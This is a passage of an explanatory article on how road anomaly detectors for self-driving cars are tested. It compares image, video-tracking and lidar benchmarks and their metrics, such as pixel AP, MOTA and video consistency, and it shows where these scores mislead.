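# Testing road anomaly detection on video, on individual objects and on lidar

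## What does a single-image road anomaly test measure, and what does it leave out?

Road anomaly detection is the task of noticing, in a car's sensor data, kinds of objects that the car's perception model did not encounter in training, such as a ladder that fell off a truck, a sheep on a country road or a tree stump. Driving models learn a fixed list of categories, which can't cover everything that might end up on a road. Road debris is also a fairly common hazard. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites figures from the American AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety showing that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

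Most research on the task starts from semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel of a camera image one label from a fixed list. The list is usually the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of European street photographs, and includes road, car and person. It has no entry for "something else", so the model has to give an unknown object a wrong label, often with great confidence. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) ran a strong segmentation model on a street scene containing a tiger, and the model labelled the tiger as a person.

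An anomaly detector therefore also gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high where none of the known classes fits. The simplest version reuses the segmentation model's own probabilities and gives a pixel a high score when even its most likely label has a low probability. The tiger example shows the weakness of this method. Newer detectors mostly work from the features of large pretrained vision networks. The detector in *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) learns how these features are distributed for each known class and gives a high score to pixels whose features are improbable under all of them.

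Whether an object counts as an anomaly depends on the training classes and has little to do with how odd it looks. A car in a strange colour still belongs to the car class. A tree lying across the road is dangerous, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) labels it an obstacle and not an anomaly, because vegetation is a known class and only the tree's position is unusual. Some cases are unavoidably ambiguous, such as whether a rickshaw is a kind of car.

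### The standard image tests

The usual tests are three sets of photographs. Fishyscapes Lost and Found reuses pictures from an older dataset, Lost and Found, which recorded small road hazards in German side streets, industrial areas and car parks. Blum and colleagues relabelled the pictures and dropped the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes covers both. This left 100 validation images and 275 hidden test images. The other two sets come from Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 types of anomaly that can appear anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object on the road ahead. All three sets remain in regular use, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*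 (2026) reports its results on them.

In each set, the labellers mark pixels as anomalous, normal or ignored. In RoadAnomaly21, the ignored regions include things like distant mountains and street lights. In RoadObstacle21, they include everything outside the road, so only about 39% of the pixels are scored, and a false alarm on a house front does not lower a detector's score.

The organisers also keep the test labels private. Blum and colleagues explain that if the test objects were public, someone could train a classifier to tell Cityscapes from exactly those objects, and it would score well without learning anything about unknown objects in general.

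### From anomaly scores to a test result

A detector flags every pixel whose anomaly score is above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Pixel AP, which some papers call AuPRC, summarises this trade-off. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 100.

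A detector that guesses at random gets a pixel AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues got 1.8% there using the segmentation model's top probability, a very poor result but still six times better than chance. On RoadAnomaly21, chance alone gives about 14% because anomalies fill 13.83% of the image area. So you can infer little about a pixel AP on one dataset from a pixel AP on another.

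The other common measure is FPR95, the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. A small FPR95 can still mean many false detections, because normal pixels are so numerous. RoadObstacle21 has about 326 normal pixels for each obstacle pixel. The best detector in the first results of Chan and colleagues had an FPR95 of 0.8% on that set, or roughly 2.7 normal pixels flagged for every obstacle pixel caught. At the 0.04% that Delić and colleagues reached in 2026, the detector flags about one normal pixel for every seven obstacle pixels it catches.

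Both measures use the test labels to find or sweep the threshold, but a car has to fix its threshold beforehand. The results therefore measure how well the scores separate anomalous pixels from normal ones, without showing whether a threshold tuned in one city would work in another.

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If an object and a prediction each have 100 pixels and share 80, their union is 120 pixels and the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Object-level tests count a prediction as a hit if its IoU reaches a minimum, often 0.5.

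Pixel AP and FPR95 weight every pixel equally, so large objects can dominate the scores. Suppose a test set contains one cow close to the camera, which fills 49,000 pixels, and ten cardboard boxes further away, which fill 100 pixels each. Detector A scores every pixel of the cow above every normal pixel but gives the boxes the same low scores as the road. It catches 98% of the anomalous pixels without a false alarm, so its pixel AP is at least 98 and its FPR95 is zero, but it finds only one of the eleven objects. Detector B finds all ten boxes cleanly and misses the cow, and its pixel AP is only a little above 2. Pixel AP therefore ranks A higher, although a car relying on A could hit any of the boxes.

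The sizes in the example are realistic, since anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 0.5% to 40% of the image. Chan and colleagues wrote that pixel measures "may neglect small anomalies", so they added a count of connected regions. On RoadAnomaly21 their best detector had a pixel AP of 85.5. When a hit required an overlap above 0.5, the same detector missed 115 of the 262 anomalous regions and produced 421 false ones.

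Pixel scores have risen considerably since then. Delić and colleagues report a pixel AP of 95.9 on RoadAnomaly21 and 95.5 on RoadObstacle21, and several rival methods score within a few points of those results. Scores on these two sets have little room left to rise, so what a pixel score cannot measure matters more.

### Two animals or one

A detector that marks two sheep standing side by side as a single region still gets a perfect pixel score. The region count does not fix this, because Chan and colleagues deliberately used an adjusted overlap that leaves out pixels belonging to neighbouring objects. In their illustration, a single prediction across two targets has an ordinary IoU of 0.50 and an adjusted IoU of 0.99. They reasoned that a car mainly needs to know about all the anomalous area ahead, and that dividing it into objects is secondary.

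Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) disagree in *OoDIS*, arguing that separating objects helps a planner anticipate how the scene may change. Their example is a mixed group of cows and sheep. Which side is right seems to depend on the objects. For a stationary ladder and box lying next to each other, the outline of the whole obstruction is probably enough to steer around. But two animals can run in different directions, and a tracker that treats them as one object can't represent that.

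OoDIS tests this by relabelling the three standard image sets object by object and scoring with instance AP, where every prediction has to match one individual object. The method of Delić and colleagues, which had pixel APs above 95, gets an instance AP of 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 41.7 on RoadObstacle21. These figures are not directly comparable with the pixel APs. Instance AP averages over IoU requirements from 50% to 95%, so an imprecise outline loses points even when the object is found, and the OoDIS version of RoadObstacle21 has 412 images instead of 327. Strict outline requirements explain only part of the gap, since the figures are still only 26.3 and 66.7 when the required IoU is 50%. CODA, a set of rare objects from ordinary driving recordings, also scores whole objects, but with boxes instead of outlines.

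### Where the object is

A camera pixel gives a direction but no distance. A box 30 cm wide at 15 m covers the same width in the image as an object one metre wide at 50 m, and a car should respond to them differently. Software can estimate depth from images, but the standard image tests do not check those estimates, because their labels give positions in the image but no distances.

Most self-driving cars measure distance directly with a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and works out the distance from the light that comes back. The usual type on cars spins a vertical stack of lasers, called beams. Each full turn gives one scan, a cloud of points around the car. In *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019), each point has three coordinates and a value for how strongly the surface reflected the beam. According to *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation*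 (2024), the 64-beam lidar used for that dataset turns ten times a second, has a range of up to 120 m and returns about 1.3 million points a second. That is about 130,000 points per scan. Ten scans a second is common, but the 32-beam lidar used for *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) turns twenty times a second and reaches 70 m at most.

According to Caesar and colleagues, cameras record edges, colour and lighting well, which helps in recognising objects. Lidar points carry less of that information but locate surfaces very accurately. Lidar also works without daylight, but its points are sparse.

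Lidar points are sparse at a distance. For STU, a lidar benchmark with real unknown objects on real roads, Nekrasov and colleagues used a car whose lidar has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees, which is a lot by current standards. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 6 cm apart at 10 m and about 31 cm apart at 50 m, so a box 30 cm high at 50 m catches one line of laser points, or possibly none. In an image from one of the same car's narrower cameras, which have 2.3 megapixels each, the box would still cover roughly 11 by 11 pixels. In practice, Behley and colleagues found that every method they tried got worse with distance, even on known classes.

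Lidar tests use the same measures as image tests, with points in place of pixels, but anomalies are even rarer. *ReinSeg* (2026), which combines lidar and cameras, reports that the STU validation set has 193,879,969 scored points in 1,960 scans, and that 87,499 of the points are anomalous. That is about 45 anomalous points in a scan of 99,000. An FPR95 of 1%, which would be respectable on a photograph, means some 1.9 million false points here against 83,000 correct ones. Like pixel AP, point AP gives more weight to large nearby objects, which collect far more points than small distant ones. Lidar tests also give every labelled point a position in metres, so testers can break the results down by distance.

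### What happens as the car gets closer

A driver who notices a box at 50 m and again at 40 m and 30 m has time to brake, but single-image tests don't measure whether a detector would also find the box each time. Every photograph in RoadAnomaly21 shows a different scene. RoadObstacle21 shows its objects at various distances, but only one distance per image, and the score pools all the images regardless of which belong together. Blum and colleagues thinned out the repetitive sequences in Lost and Found because near-identical frames add little to a test of single images.

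Putting the frames back would not be enough either, because the pixel score gives the most weight to the frames in which it is nearly too late to act. An object's area in the image grows with the inverse square of its distance, so a box covers 25 times as many pixels at 10 m as at 50 m. Take five frames of one approach, at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 m. A detector that detects nothing until 20 m still finds about 85% of the box's pixels over the five frames. At 50 km/h, 20 m is about a second and a half of driving.

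A single-image test cannot measure flicker. One detector may find a box on the road late and then keep detecting it, while another finds it early but loses it in every third frame. Both could have the same pixel AP, but they would need quite different braking software. To tell them apart, a test needs consecutive frames and labels that follow each object from one frame to the next. A few video datasets from 2022 have both, including Street Obstacle Sequences, which has 20 sequences of objects that its makers placed on real streets.

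## How can a detector be tested on following an unknown obstacle through a video?

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduces three video collections for testing this, including Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS). The detector has to detect an unknown object as early as possible and keep the same identity number on it in every frame until it leaves the picture. The older image sets could not support this test, mainly because labelling enough consecutive frames pixel by pixel takes so much work.

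### Staged, simulated and moving obstacles

SOS contains 20 video sequences of objects on real streets, filmed from a vehicle that started 20 metres away and drove towards them. The objects are of 13 types that have no class in Cityscapes, including boxes, balls, umbrellas, a crutch and a gnome. The camera recorded 25 frames a second, and labellers outlined the obstacles in every eighth frame, 1,129 frames in total. Each obstacle keeps one identity number throughout its sequence, and the labels also give its distance, estimated from markings on the street. As in RoadObstacle21, the evaluation covers only the road and ignores the other 76.5% of the pixels. Obstacles fill 0.21% of the picture, so random guessing would give a pixel AP of about 0.9%.

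Staging such scenes is slow and limits the choice of objects, so the second collection, CARLA-WildLife, comes from the driving simulator CARLA. It has 26 sequences at 10 frames a second, with 18 types of object built from free 3D models, including dogs, crocodiles, canoes and jet skis. Up to four objects appear in one frame. A virtual car drives towards them at no more than 50 km/h, and some are over 40 metres away. The simulator supplies the exact outline and identity of each object in every frame and the distance of every pixel, with no manual labelling. However, the images are artificial. For example, the team turned off motion blur.

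The obstacles in SOS stand still, but the third collection, Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS), has 44 real sequences of moving ones, mostly dogs, rolling or bouncing balls, skateboards and bags. Some were filmed with a static camera and some from a moving vehicle. The first release, *Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences* (October 2022), contained only images, so Maag and colleagues could show examples from it but not report scores. Shoeb, Chan and colleagues needed labels for their experiments in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) and published them. The labels cover 938 frames, again every eighth one, according to the *Obstacle Sequence Challenge*, a 2024 competition on SOS and WOS that the Technical University of Berlin maintains.

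The labels of all three sets are now public, unlike the test labels of the image benchmarks. Maag and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the videos, but nothing enforces this. Entrants to the challenge compute their own scores with the organisers' code and submit them.

### Scoring a track

To score a tracker, the evaluation first pairs its predicted objects with the labelled ones in every labelled frame. A labelled object without a partner is a miss, and a prediction without a partner is a false alarm. If the predictions paired with one labelled object change their identity number along the way, that is an identity switch. The most widely quoted tracking measure, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), adds up all three:

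MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / labelled objects

Errors and labelled objects are counted in every frame, so a box visible in 50 labelled frames counts as 50 labelled objects. A perfect tracker scores 1, and there is no lower limit, because a tracker can produce any number of false alarms. Suppose a detector finds that box in 45 of its 50 frames, always under the same number, but also flags a manhole cover in every frame. It makes 5 misses, 50 false alarms and no number changes, or 55 errors in total, so its MOTA is 1 − 55/50 = −0.1. A program that never flags anything scores higher, at 0, because its only errors are 50 misses.

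MOTP (multiple object tracking precision) measures how well the positions agree:

MOTP = sum of the distances between paired centres / number of pairs

A lower MOTP is better here. The distances are in pixels, and a pixel covers more of the road at 20 metres than at five. The sum includes only successful pairs, so a tracker that finds only the easy objects can get a good MOTP.

Other measures look at one obstacle at a time. An obstacle is mostly tracked if the tracker follows it for at least 80% of its frames, mostly lost if it does so for less than 20%, and partially tracked in between. Tracking length gives the same information as a fraction:

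tracking length = frames in which the obstacle is tracked / frames in which it appears

In SOS this count also uses the seven unlabelled frames between two labelled ones. If the tracker has matched an obstacle in one labelled frame, the frames that follow count as tracked as long as the same identity number persists. A detector that loses the obstacle between two labelled frames gets a lower tracking length, although the gap would not affect its MOTA. False alarms do not affect any of these per-obstacle measures.

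*HOTA* (2020), which proposes an alternative tracking measure, criticises MOTA for giving too much weight to detection and too little to association, the linking of detections over time. MOTA also treats all misses alike, whether the obstacle is 18 metres away or three. All the tracking measures work with whole objects, so they give little information about whether an outline stays steady. The video consistency measure that Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied to SOS in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* is meant to test that.

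### The baseline tracker

Maag and colleagues also built a simple tracker, so that later work would have something to beat. It starts from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, which gives each pixel a probability *p* for every known class. The anomaly score is the entropy of those probabilities:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the known classes

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The network also had extra training to produce high entropy on objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. COCO's categories include umbrellas, bottles, sports balls, dogs and skateboards, so some of the test objects are outside the Cityscapes classes but probably not entirely new to the network.

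Next, the method flags all road pixels whose entropy exceeds a threshold and groups connected flagged pixels into regions. The team optimised the threshold separately for each dataset, which a car on the road could not do, and arrived at 0.72 for SOS and 0.81 for CARLA-WildLife.

Many of the flagged regions are false alarms, so a second, much smaller model is meant to remove them. It is a logistic regression that uses each region's entropy, shape, size and position to estimate whether there is a real obstacle. This filter needs labelled regions for training. In the main experiments, the filter tested on SOS was trained on CARLA-WildLife and vice versa, so it had no labels from the dataset it was tested on. In a second version, the filter was trained on all sequences of the same dataset except the one under test.

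The tracking itself requires no training and works on the regions that survive the filter:

1. It merges regions in the same frame that lie close together, since one object often breaks into pieces.
2. It matches regions with those of the previous frame if their centres are close.
3. It matches regions that overlap sufficiently from one frame to the next.
4. For an object that has vanished for a few frames, it fits a straight line through the earlier positions, estimates where the object should be now, and reconnects a region that turns up there.
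5. It gives a new identity number to every region that is still unmatched.

The table shows the results. Region F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of obstacles found with the share of predicted regions that are real obstacles.

| | SOS, filter trained on simulation | SOS, filter trained on other SOS sequences | CARLA-WildLife, filter trained on SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel AP | 85.56 | 85.56 | 79.54 |
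| FPR95 (%) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Region F1 | 35.84 | 50.27 | 45.46 |
| MOTA | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Identity switches per labelled object | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.028 |
| MOTP (pixels) | 12.3 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mostly tracked / partially tracked / mostly lost | 9 / 14 / 3 | 10 / 13 / 3 | 24 / 30 / 8 |
| Tracking length | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Only 3 of the 26 obstacles in SOS and 8 of the 62 in CARLA-WildLife counted as mostly lost. On average, though, the tracker followed an obstacle for only a little over half of its frames. One more or one fewer lost obstacle in SOS would change the share there by about four percentage points, so the similar proportions on the two sets don't prove much.

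### High pixel scores, low tracking scores

With the first filter, the baseline had a MOTA of −0.08 on SOS, slightly worse than the 0 a program would score by never flagging anything, even though its pixel AP was above 85. Maag and colleagues attribute the low MOTA to a high number of false regions, and the other figures support this. The score means 108 errors for every 100 labelled objects. Only about six of these are identity switches, and the tracking length suggests that around 45 more are misses, which leaves roughly 57 false alarms. The same rough calculation gives about 19 false alarms per 100 labelled objects with the second filter, and about 11 on CARLA-WildLife, while misses hardly change.

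Such false alarms barely affect pixel scores. An SOS frame has about 480,000 scored road pixels that belong to no obstacle, so an FPR95 of 1.26% means that about 6,000 of them are wrongly flagged. FPR95 would be the same whether those pixels formed a single blob or thirty separate patches of 200 pixels, but MOTA would count one false alarm in the first case and thirty in the second. The filter doesn't change the pixel scores either, because it operates on regions after the pixels have their entropy values. With either filter, the tracker mostly tracked one of the scooters in SOS and partially tracked the other, but MOTA was 0.25 with one filter and −3.57 with the other.

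A second reason is that the two kinds of score cover different areas. The pixel measures use only the hand-labelled road, whereas a working system has to estimate where the road is. Shoeb and colleagues tested the effect of this with the same kind of tracker and a newer detector, RbA ("rejected by all"), which flags pixels that fit none of the known classes. They found many false alarms on pavements that the system had mistaken for road. Their MOTA on SOS was 0.36. It rose to 0.68 when they supplied the true road area, and fell to −1.57 when they removed the false-alarm filter. They also report that the tracking steps were almost perfect on hand-labelled obstacles, so the weak point, at least on these sequences, was the detections that the tracker received.

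Tracking remains difficult despite better pixel scores. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) reported a pixel AP of 93.34 on SOS but a tracking accuracy (MOTA) of −0.03.

Anyone comparing results should also check which version of the baseline was used. The challenge lists the baseline's MOTA on SOS as 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the table above and far from the −0.08 in the original main results, so later comparisons seem to use the version whose filter learned from SOS labels. That filter never trained on the sequence under test, but the same obstacles appear in more than one sequence. Maag and colleagues consider the split sound because the region features differ between sequences. The filter could still have learned what false alarms look like on these particular streets, an advantage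 that a car in a new city wouldn't have.

### Distance and speed

Pixel AP also falls steeply with distance, which the single figure of 85.56 does not show. On SOS, Maag and colleagues measured a pixel AP of 82.49 for obstacles within four metres, 45.79 between eight and 12 metres and 24.26 between 16 and 20 metres. Part of the decline is an artefact, because distant obstacles have fewer pixels and pixel AP falls when anomalous pixels are rarer. Region F1 is less affected by this, but with the second filter it still fell from about 50 within eight metres to about 30 beyond 12. Results were worst for flat or thin objects, and region F1 was zero for the crutch. In the simulated set, the tracker mostly lost all three stacks of folded cartons and all four crows.

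SOS cannot measure how a detector performs beyond 20 metres, because its sequences start at that distance. The frame counts also imply that the vehicle approaches at about walking pace. The 1,129 labelled frames make about 56 per sequence, and labelling every eighth frame at 25 frames a second gives one labelled frame every 0.32 seconds, so an average sequence lasts around 18 seconds. If the vehicle covers some 20 metres in that time, it moves at roughly 4 km/h.

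A car travelling at 50 km/h needs more room than that to stop. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, it covers about 14 metres before the brakes act and another 13 while braking. That is 27 metres in total, so every SOS sequence begins when the car is already too close to stop. If it reacts in half a second, it needs just under 20 metres and would have to detect the obstacle in the first frame, at the distance where the baseline is weakest. SOS is more informative about slow streets, because the same car with a one-second reaction stops from 30 km/h in about 13 metres.

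The slow approach also limits what a tracking score on SOS can show. At 50 km/h, the same approach would give only four or five labelled frames instead of 56. If a detector loses an obstacle for ten video frames, an SOS vehicle travels less than half a metre in that time, while the faster car would travel 5.6 metres. Consecutive SOS frames are also nearly identical, which makes it easy to match an obstacle by its overlap with the previous frame. A good tracking length on SOS is therefore evidence that a detector can keep following a static obstacle over many similar views, but weak evidence that it could do so from a car in normal traffic.

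CARLA-WildLife partly fills the gap, because its virtual car is faster and its obstacles are further away. With the second filter, the baseline's region F1 there was about 37 between 20 and 40 metres and about 12 between 40 and 65 metres. The nearer range includes the 27-metre stopping distance, so the baseline was already unreliable in the range where the car would need to detect an obstacle to stop in time. It is uncertain how well simulated results carry over to real cameras, and no real sequence in the three collections tests the same distances at the same speed.

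### Obstacles that move

A moving obstacle makes matching harder. Shoeb and colleagues point out that their tracker has no model of motion and relies on detections changing little from frame to frame. A ball 22 cm wide that rolls across the road at 3 m/s moves 12 cm between two video frames, so the IoU of its old and new outlines is only about 0.2. At twice that speed the outlines no longer overlap, and the tracker has to rely on the distance between their centres.

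The baseline's results on WOS partly fit this picture. Its pixel AP was 94.92, almost ten points higher than on SOS, but its MOTA dropped from 0.32 to 0.13 and its average centre error grew from 12 to 51 pixels. Motion probably isn't the whole explanation, because region F1, which involves no matching between frames, was also much lower on WOS (30 against 50). False alarms on pavements do not account for the difference either, because RbA with the true road area reached a MOTA of only 0.46 on WOS, compared with 0.68 on SOS. Separating the causes would require individual counts of misses, false alarms and identity switches, but the challenge's leaderboard gives only the combined score.

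### Finding unknown objects in old recordings

Tracks are also useful offline. A company with thousands of hours of video may want to collect all the scenes in which its cars met some unfamiliar object, either to add them to the training data or to investigate an accident. It can't search by class because the perception model has no class for the object.

Maag and colleagues tried grouping the detections by appearance. They cut each detected obstacle out of its frame, extracted features from it with an image classification network, compressed the features to two dimensions and ran a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. They did this once with all detections and once with only those the tracker followed for at least ten frames.

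Using the tracks improved all their cluster measures. On SOS, the average number of object types per cluster fell from 2.52 to 1.79, and the average number of clusters per object type fell from 2.82 to 1.91. The ideal for both is 1. The share of an individual object's detections that ended up in the same cluster rose from 87% to 90%. The gains on CARLA-WildLife were similar. Much of the improvement comes from discarding data, since the ten-frame rule cut the SOS detections from 1,437 to 888. False alarms tend to be brief, so removing short tracks improves the clusters, but it also removes real obstacles that were detected only briefly, and none of the cluster measures reflects that loss.

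On the WOS videos, which had no labels at the time, the method found clusters of dogs, balls, bags and skateboards. It also found false alarms, which formed clusters of legs, pavements and shadows. The three dogs in the recordings ended up in separate clusters, each containing several sequences of one dog in different poses and surroundings. The method groups things that look alike, so someone who wants every dog would have to find and merge the dog clusters by hand.

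Shoeb and colleagues replaced the clusters with text queries, so a user can type "dog" and get the matching sequences. Their system detects and tracks obstacles, drops tracks shorter than ten frames and converts each cut-out into a vector with CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and matching descriptions close together. It compares the query's vector with that of every cut-out in a track and ranks the track by its best match. One clear view near the car is therefore enough to retrieve the whole sequence, including distant frames where the object is hard to recognise.

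The first test used hand-labelled obstacles and tracks, to exclude detection errors. Searching with cut-outs worked much better than searching with complete frames, in which the obstacle is usually a tiny part of the scene, and tracks improved the results further. With real detections from RbA, the area under the precision-recall curve for retrieval was 52 on SOS, 59 on WOS and 37 on CARLA-WildLife. With the older entropy detector it was 38, 26 and 26. On WOS, RbA's retrieval score was more than twice the entropy detector's, although its pixel AP was slightly lower. Region F1 ranked the two detectors in the same order as the retrieval score. Removing the false-alarm filter more than halved RbA's retrieval score on SOS, to 24.

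Every query named a type of object that the searched dataset contained, so the study measured only how well the system finds objects that are present. The datasets are tiny compared with a fleet's archive. An investigator who asks whether any car has ever encountered a kangaroo also needs to trust an empty result. Shoeb and colleagues note that their detector did not find every obstacle, so an empty result could also mean that a car filmed a kangaroo but the detector missed it.

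## Do detectors give steady answers from one frame to the next?

A tracker can keep the same ID number on an obstacle while the detected outline keeps changing. The detector may flag a whole box in one frame, only its left half in the next, and the box plus a strip of road in the one after. These changes barely affect tracking scores, but a car that steers around the outline would have to revise its path every time. Rai and colleagues set out to measure how steady the outlines are. They attribute much of the flicker to detectors that process every frame separately, and they compared nine of these with four that process several frames together.

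### Four sets of driving sequences

Three of the four test sets reuse older recordings: SOS, which shows slow approaches to objects placed on the road; the Lost and Found sequences; and Lidar-SOD, which shows small obstacles on Indian roads and includes lidar data. After filtering, these contain 1,004, 1,779 and 2,421 labelled frames respectively. The filter kept only obstacles on the road and dropped those below 225 pixels (a 15 by 15 patch) in SOS and Lost and Found, and below 100 pixels in Lidar-SOD. Obstacles look that small when they are still far away, so the test partly skips the start of each approach, when a warning would be most useful.

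The fourth set, Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle (AsRO), is new. Rai and colleagues built it from ApolloScape, a Chinese driving dataset with 143,000 video frames. They found 51,865 frames that contain a traffic cone, road pole, tricycle, group of tricycles or dustbin, then removed every obstacle whose centre is not on the road. This left 12,480 frames in 12 sequences.

They present AsRO as a test on long videos, with an average of 1,192.7 frames per sequence, but 12,480 frames in 12 sequences average only 1,040. Their averages for SOS and Lidar-SOD match the frame counts before filtering, so the AsRO average probably does too. If so, filtering removed about 1,800 frames from the AsRO sequences, and consecutive frames in the test may not be consecutive in time.

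According to Rai and colleagues, SOS is the most densely labelled of the four sets, at about three frames a second. AsRO's 1,040 frames must therefore span more than five minutes of driving, but any one obstacle is in view only briefly, since a car passes a traffic cone in a few seconds.

### Video consistency

The measure that Rai and colleagues use, video consistency or VC, comes from earlier work on labelling ordinary videos. It looks at a window of T consecutive frames. Let A₁ to A_T be the true obstacle areas in those frames and P₁ to P_T the areas that the detector flags:

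VC = |(P₁ ∩ … ∩ P_T) ∩ (A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T)| / |A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T|

Some pixels belong to the obstacle in every frame of the window. VC is the fraction of these pixels that the detector also flags in every frame. If 1,000 pixels show the obstacle throughout and the detector flags 600 of them throughout, VC is 0.6.

This rule is strict. A detector that finds the obstacle perfectly in seven frames and loses it in the eighth gets 0 for an eight-frame window, the same as a detector that never finds it. The score also depends heavily on the length of the window. If a detector loses a box in every third frame, one in three two-frame windows has no gap, but every window of three or more frames has one, so VC is 0. Rai and colleagues do not state how long their windows are.

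VC has an obvious loophole, because a detector that flags the entire road in every frame gets a perfect 1. To close it, Rai and colleagues also compute VC for the background, meaning everything that is not an obstacle, and combine the two:

VC* = 2 · VC(obstacle) · VC / (VC(obstacle) + VC)

VC* is the harmonic mean of VC on the obstacle and VC on the background, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a detector always flags the same half of the road, including the obstacle. Its VC is 1.0 on the obstacle and 0.5 on the background, so its VC* is 0.67. A more selective detector with 0.6 on the obstacle and 0.99 on the background gets 0.75. Obstacle VC alone would have ranked the first detector higher.

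VC* still penalizes false alarms only lightly because the background is so large. On SOS, 1% of the scored road is about 4,800 pixels, slightly more than the obstacles in an average frame cover. Cutting the careful detector's false pixels from 1% of the road to 0.1% would raise its VC* only from 0.747 to 0.750. Raising its obstacle VC from 0.60 to 0.65 would raise VC* to 0.785. False alarms that change position between frames lower VC* more than stationary ones. If the detector flags a different 1% of the road in each of eight frames, its background VC drops to 0.92, but its VC* is still 0.73. In practice, VC* drops substantially when a detector flags large parts of the road, but barely changes when it occasionally flags a nonexistent obstacle that would make a car brake unnecessarily.

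### The choice of threshold

Computing VC requires a yes or no for every pixel, and therefore a threshold on the anomaly score. Pixel AP does not depend on any single threshold, and neither does AuROC, the probability that a random obstacle pixel scores higher than a random normal pixel. Rai and colleagues do not state which threshold they used for VC, and their results suggest that the choice matters a great deal.

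Three of their detectors apply simple formulas to the same type of network. If *x*ₖ is the network's support for known class *k*, the anomaly scores are:

- Max Softmax: 1 − max *x*ₖ
- Max Logit: −max *x*ₖ
- Energy: −log Σ exp(*x*ₖ)

On SOS their AuROCs are 96.99, 96.94 and 95.20, so they separate obstacles from road about equally well. But their VC* values, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 13.32, 60.21 and 0.00. The third detector, Energy, also gets 0.00 on Lost and Found and Lidar-SOD.

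A plausible explanation is that the three scores occupy different ranges. As written, the first two formulas differ by exactly 1, although Max Logit should use the support before normalisation, which slightly changes the ranking of the pixels. Energy is up to 2.9 lower than Max Logit, with the largest gap when 19 classes have equal support. With one threshold for all three, the first detector might flag too much or too little, the second about the right amount, and the third nothing. VC* is zero both for a detector that flags nothing and for one that flags everything, so a zero could result from either error.

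Max Logit has the best VC* of all 13 detectors on SOS, 60.21, even though it processes one frame at a time. Perhaps steady answers do not require video input, or the threshold happened to suit Max Logit. Computing VC* over a range of thresholds would settle this, as would tuning each detector's threshold on separate recordings. Until someone does this, differences in VC* between detectors will partly reflect differences in their score ranges.

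### The same pixels from a moving car

VC also assumes that an obstacle stays in roughly the same place in the image. That is reasonable for a distant scene or a slow camera, but objects on the road move down the image as a car approaches them.

A box 30 cm high stands straight ahead of a camera mounted 1.4 m above a flat road. As the car approaches, the box moves down in the image. Once its top edge is lower than its bottom edge was at the start, the old and new outlines share no pixels. This happens when the remaining distance falls to (1.4 − 0.3)/1.4 = 79% of the original, whatever lens the camera has. A box that starts 20 metres away no longer overlaps its original outline after 4.3 metres of driving. For the SOS vehicle, at walking pace, that takes about four seconds, or 12 labelled frames. At 50 km/h it takes 0.31 seconds, about the gap between two labelled frames.

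Once the outlines no longer overlap, the denominator of VC is zero and the score is undefined. Evaluators must skip or shorten such windows, so the test gives most weight to large obstacles and slow approaches. A window over a whole AsRO sequence would not work, because no obstacle's outlines would still overlap after five minutes. Even with short windows, AsRO's sparse labels make overlap rare for small objects such as cones when the car drives at normal city speed.

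Tian, Gao and colleagues (*Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos*, 2024) avoid this problem by correcting for the motion of the car. Their videos come from the CARLA simulator, run at 60 frames a second and have obstacles 10 to 50 metres ahead. The simulator provides the depth of every pixel and the exact position of the camera. They use these to compute where a detector's predicted mask should appear one second later, then measure the IoU between this shifted mask and the one the detector actually predicts at that time.

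Their measure has a different weakness because it compares predictions only with each other. A detector called GMMSeg had a pixel AP of 1.97 on these videos but a consistency of 83.84%, while PEBAL had a pixel AP of 52.48 and a consistency of 57.05%. At the threshold used for the masks, which catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, GMMSeg also flags about two thirds of the normal pixels. Masks that large overlap heavily even when they are wrong. A useful test would probably combine Tian's correction for motion and VC's comparison with the true obstacle. On real roads this requires depth and camera positions, which a car with a lidar can supply.

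Tian and colleagues also measured the effect of slow computation by scoring each prediction against the true mask at the moment the detector finishes. PEBAL takes 587 milliseconds per frame, and its pixel AP fell from 52.48 to 16.71. RPL takes 19 milliseconds, and its pixel AP fell only from 64.69 to 61.79. These results come from 20 simulated validation sequences, but they show that a prediction can be accurate for the frame the detector processed and still be out of date by the time it is ready.

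### Two detectors built on SAM 2

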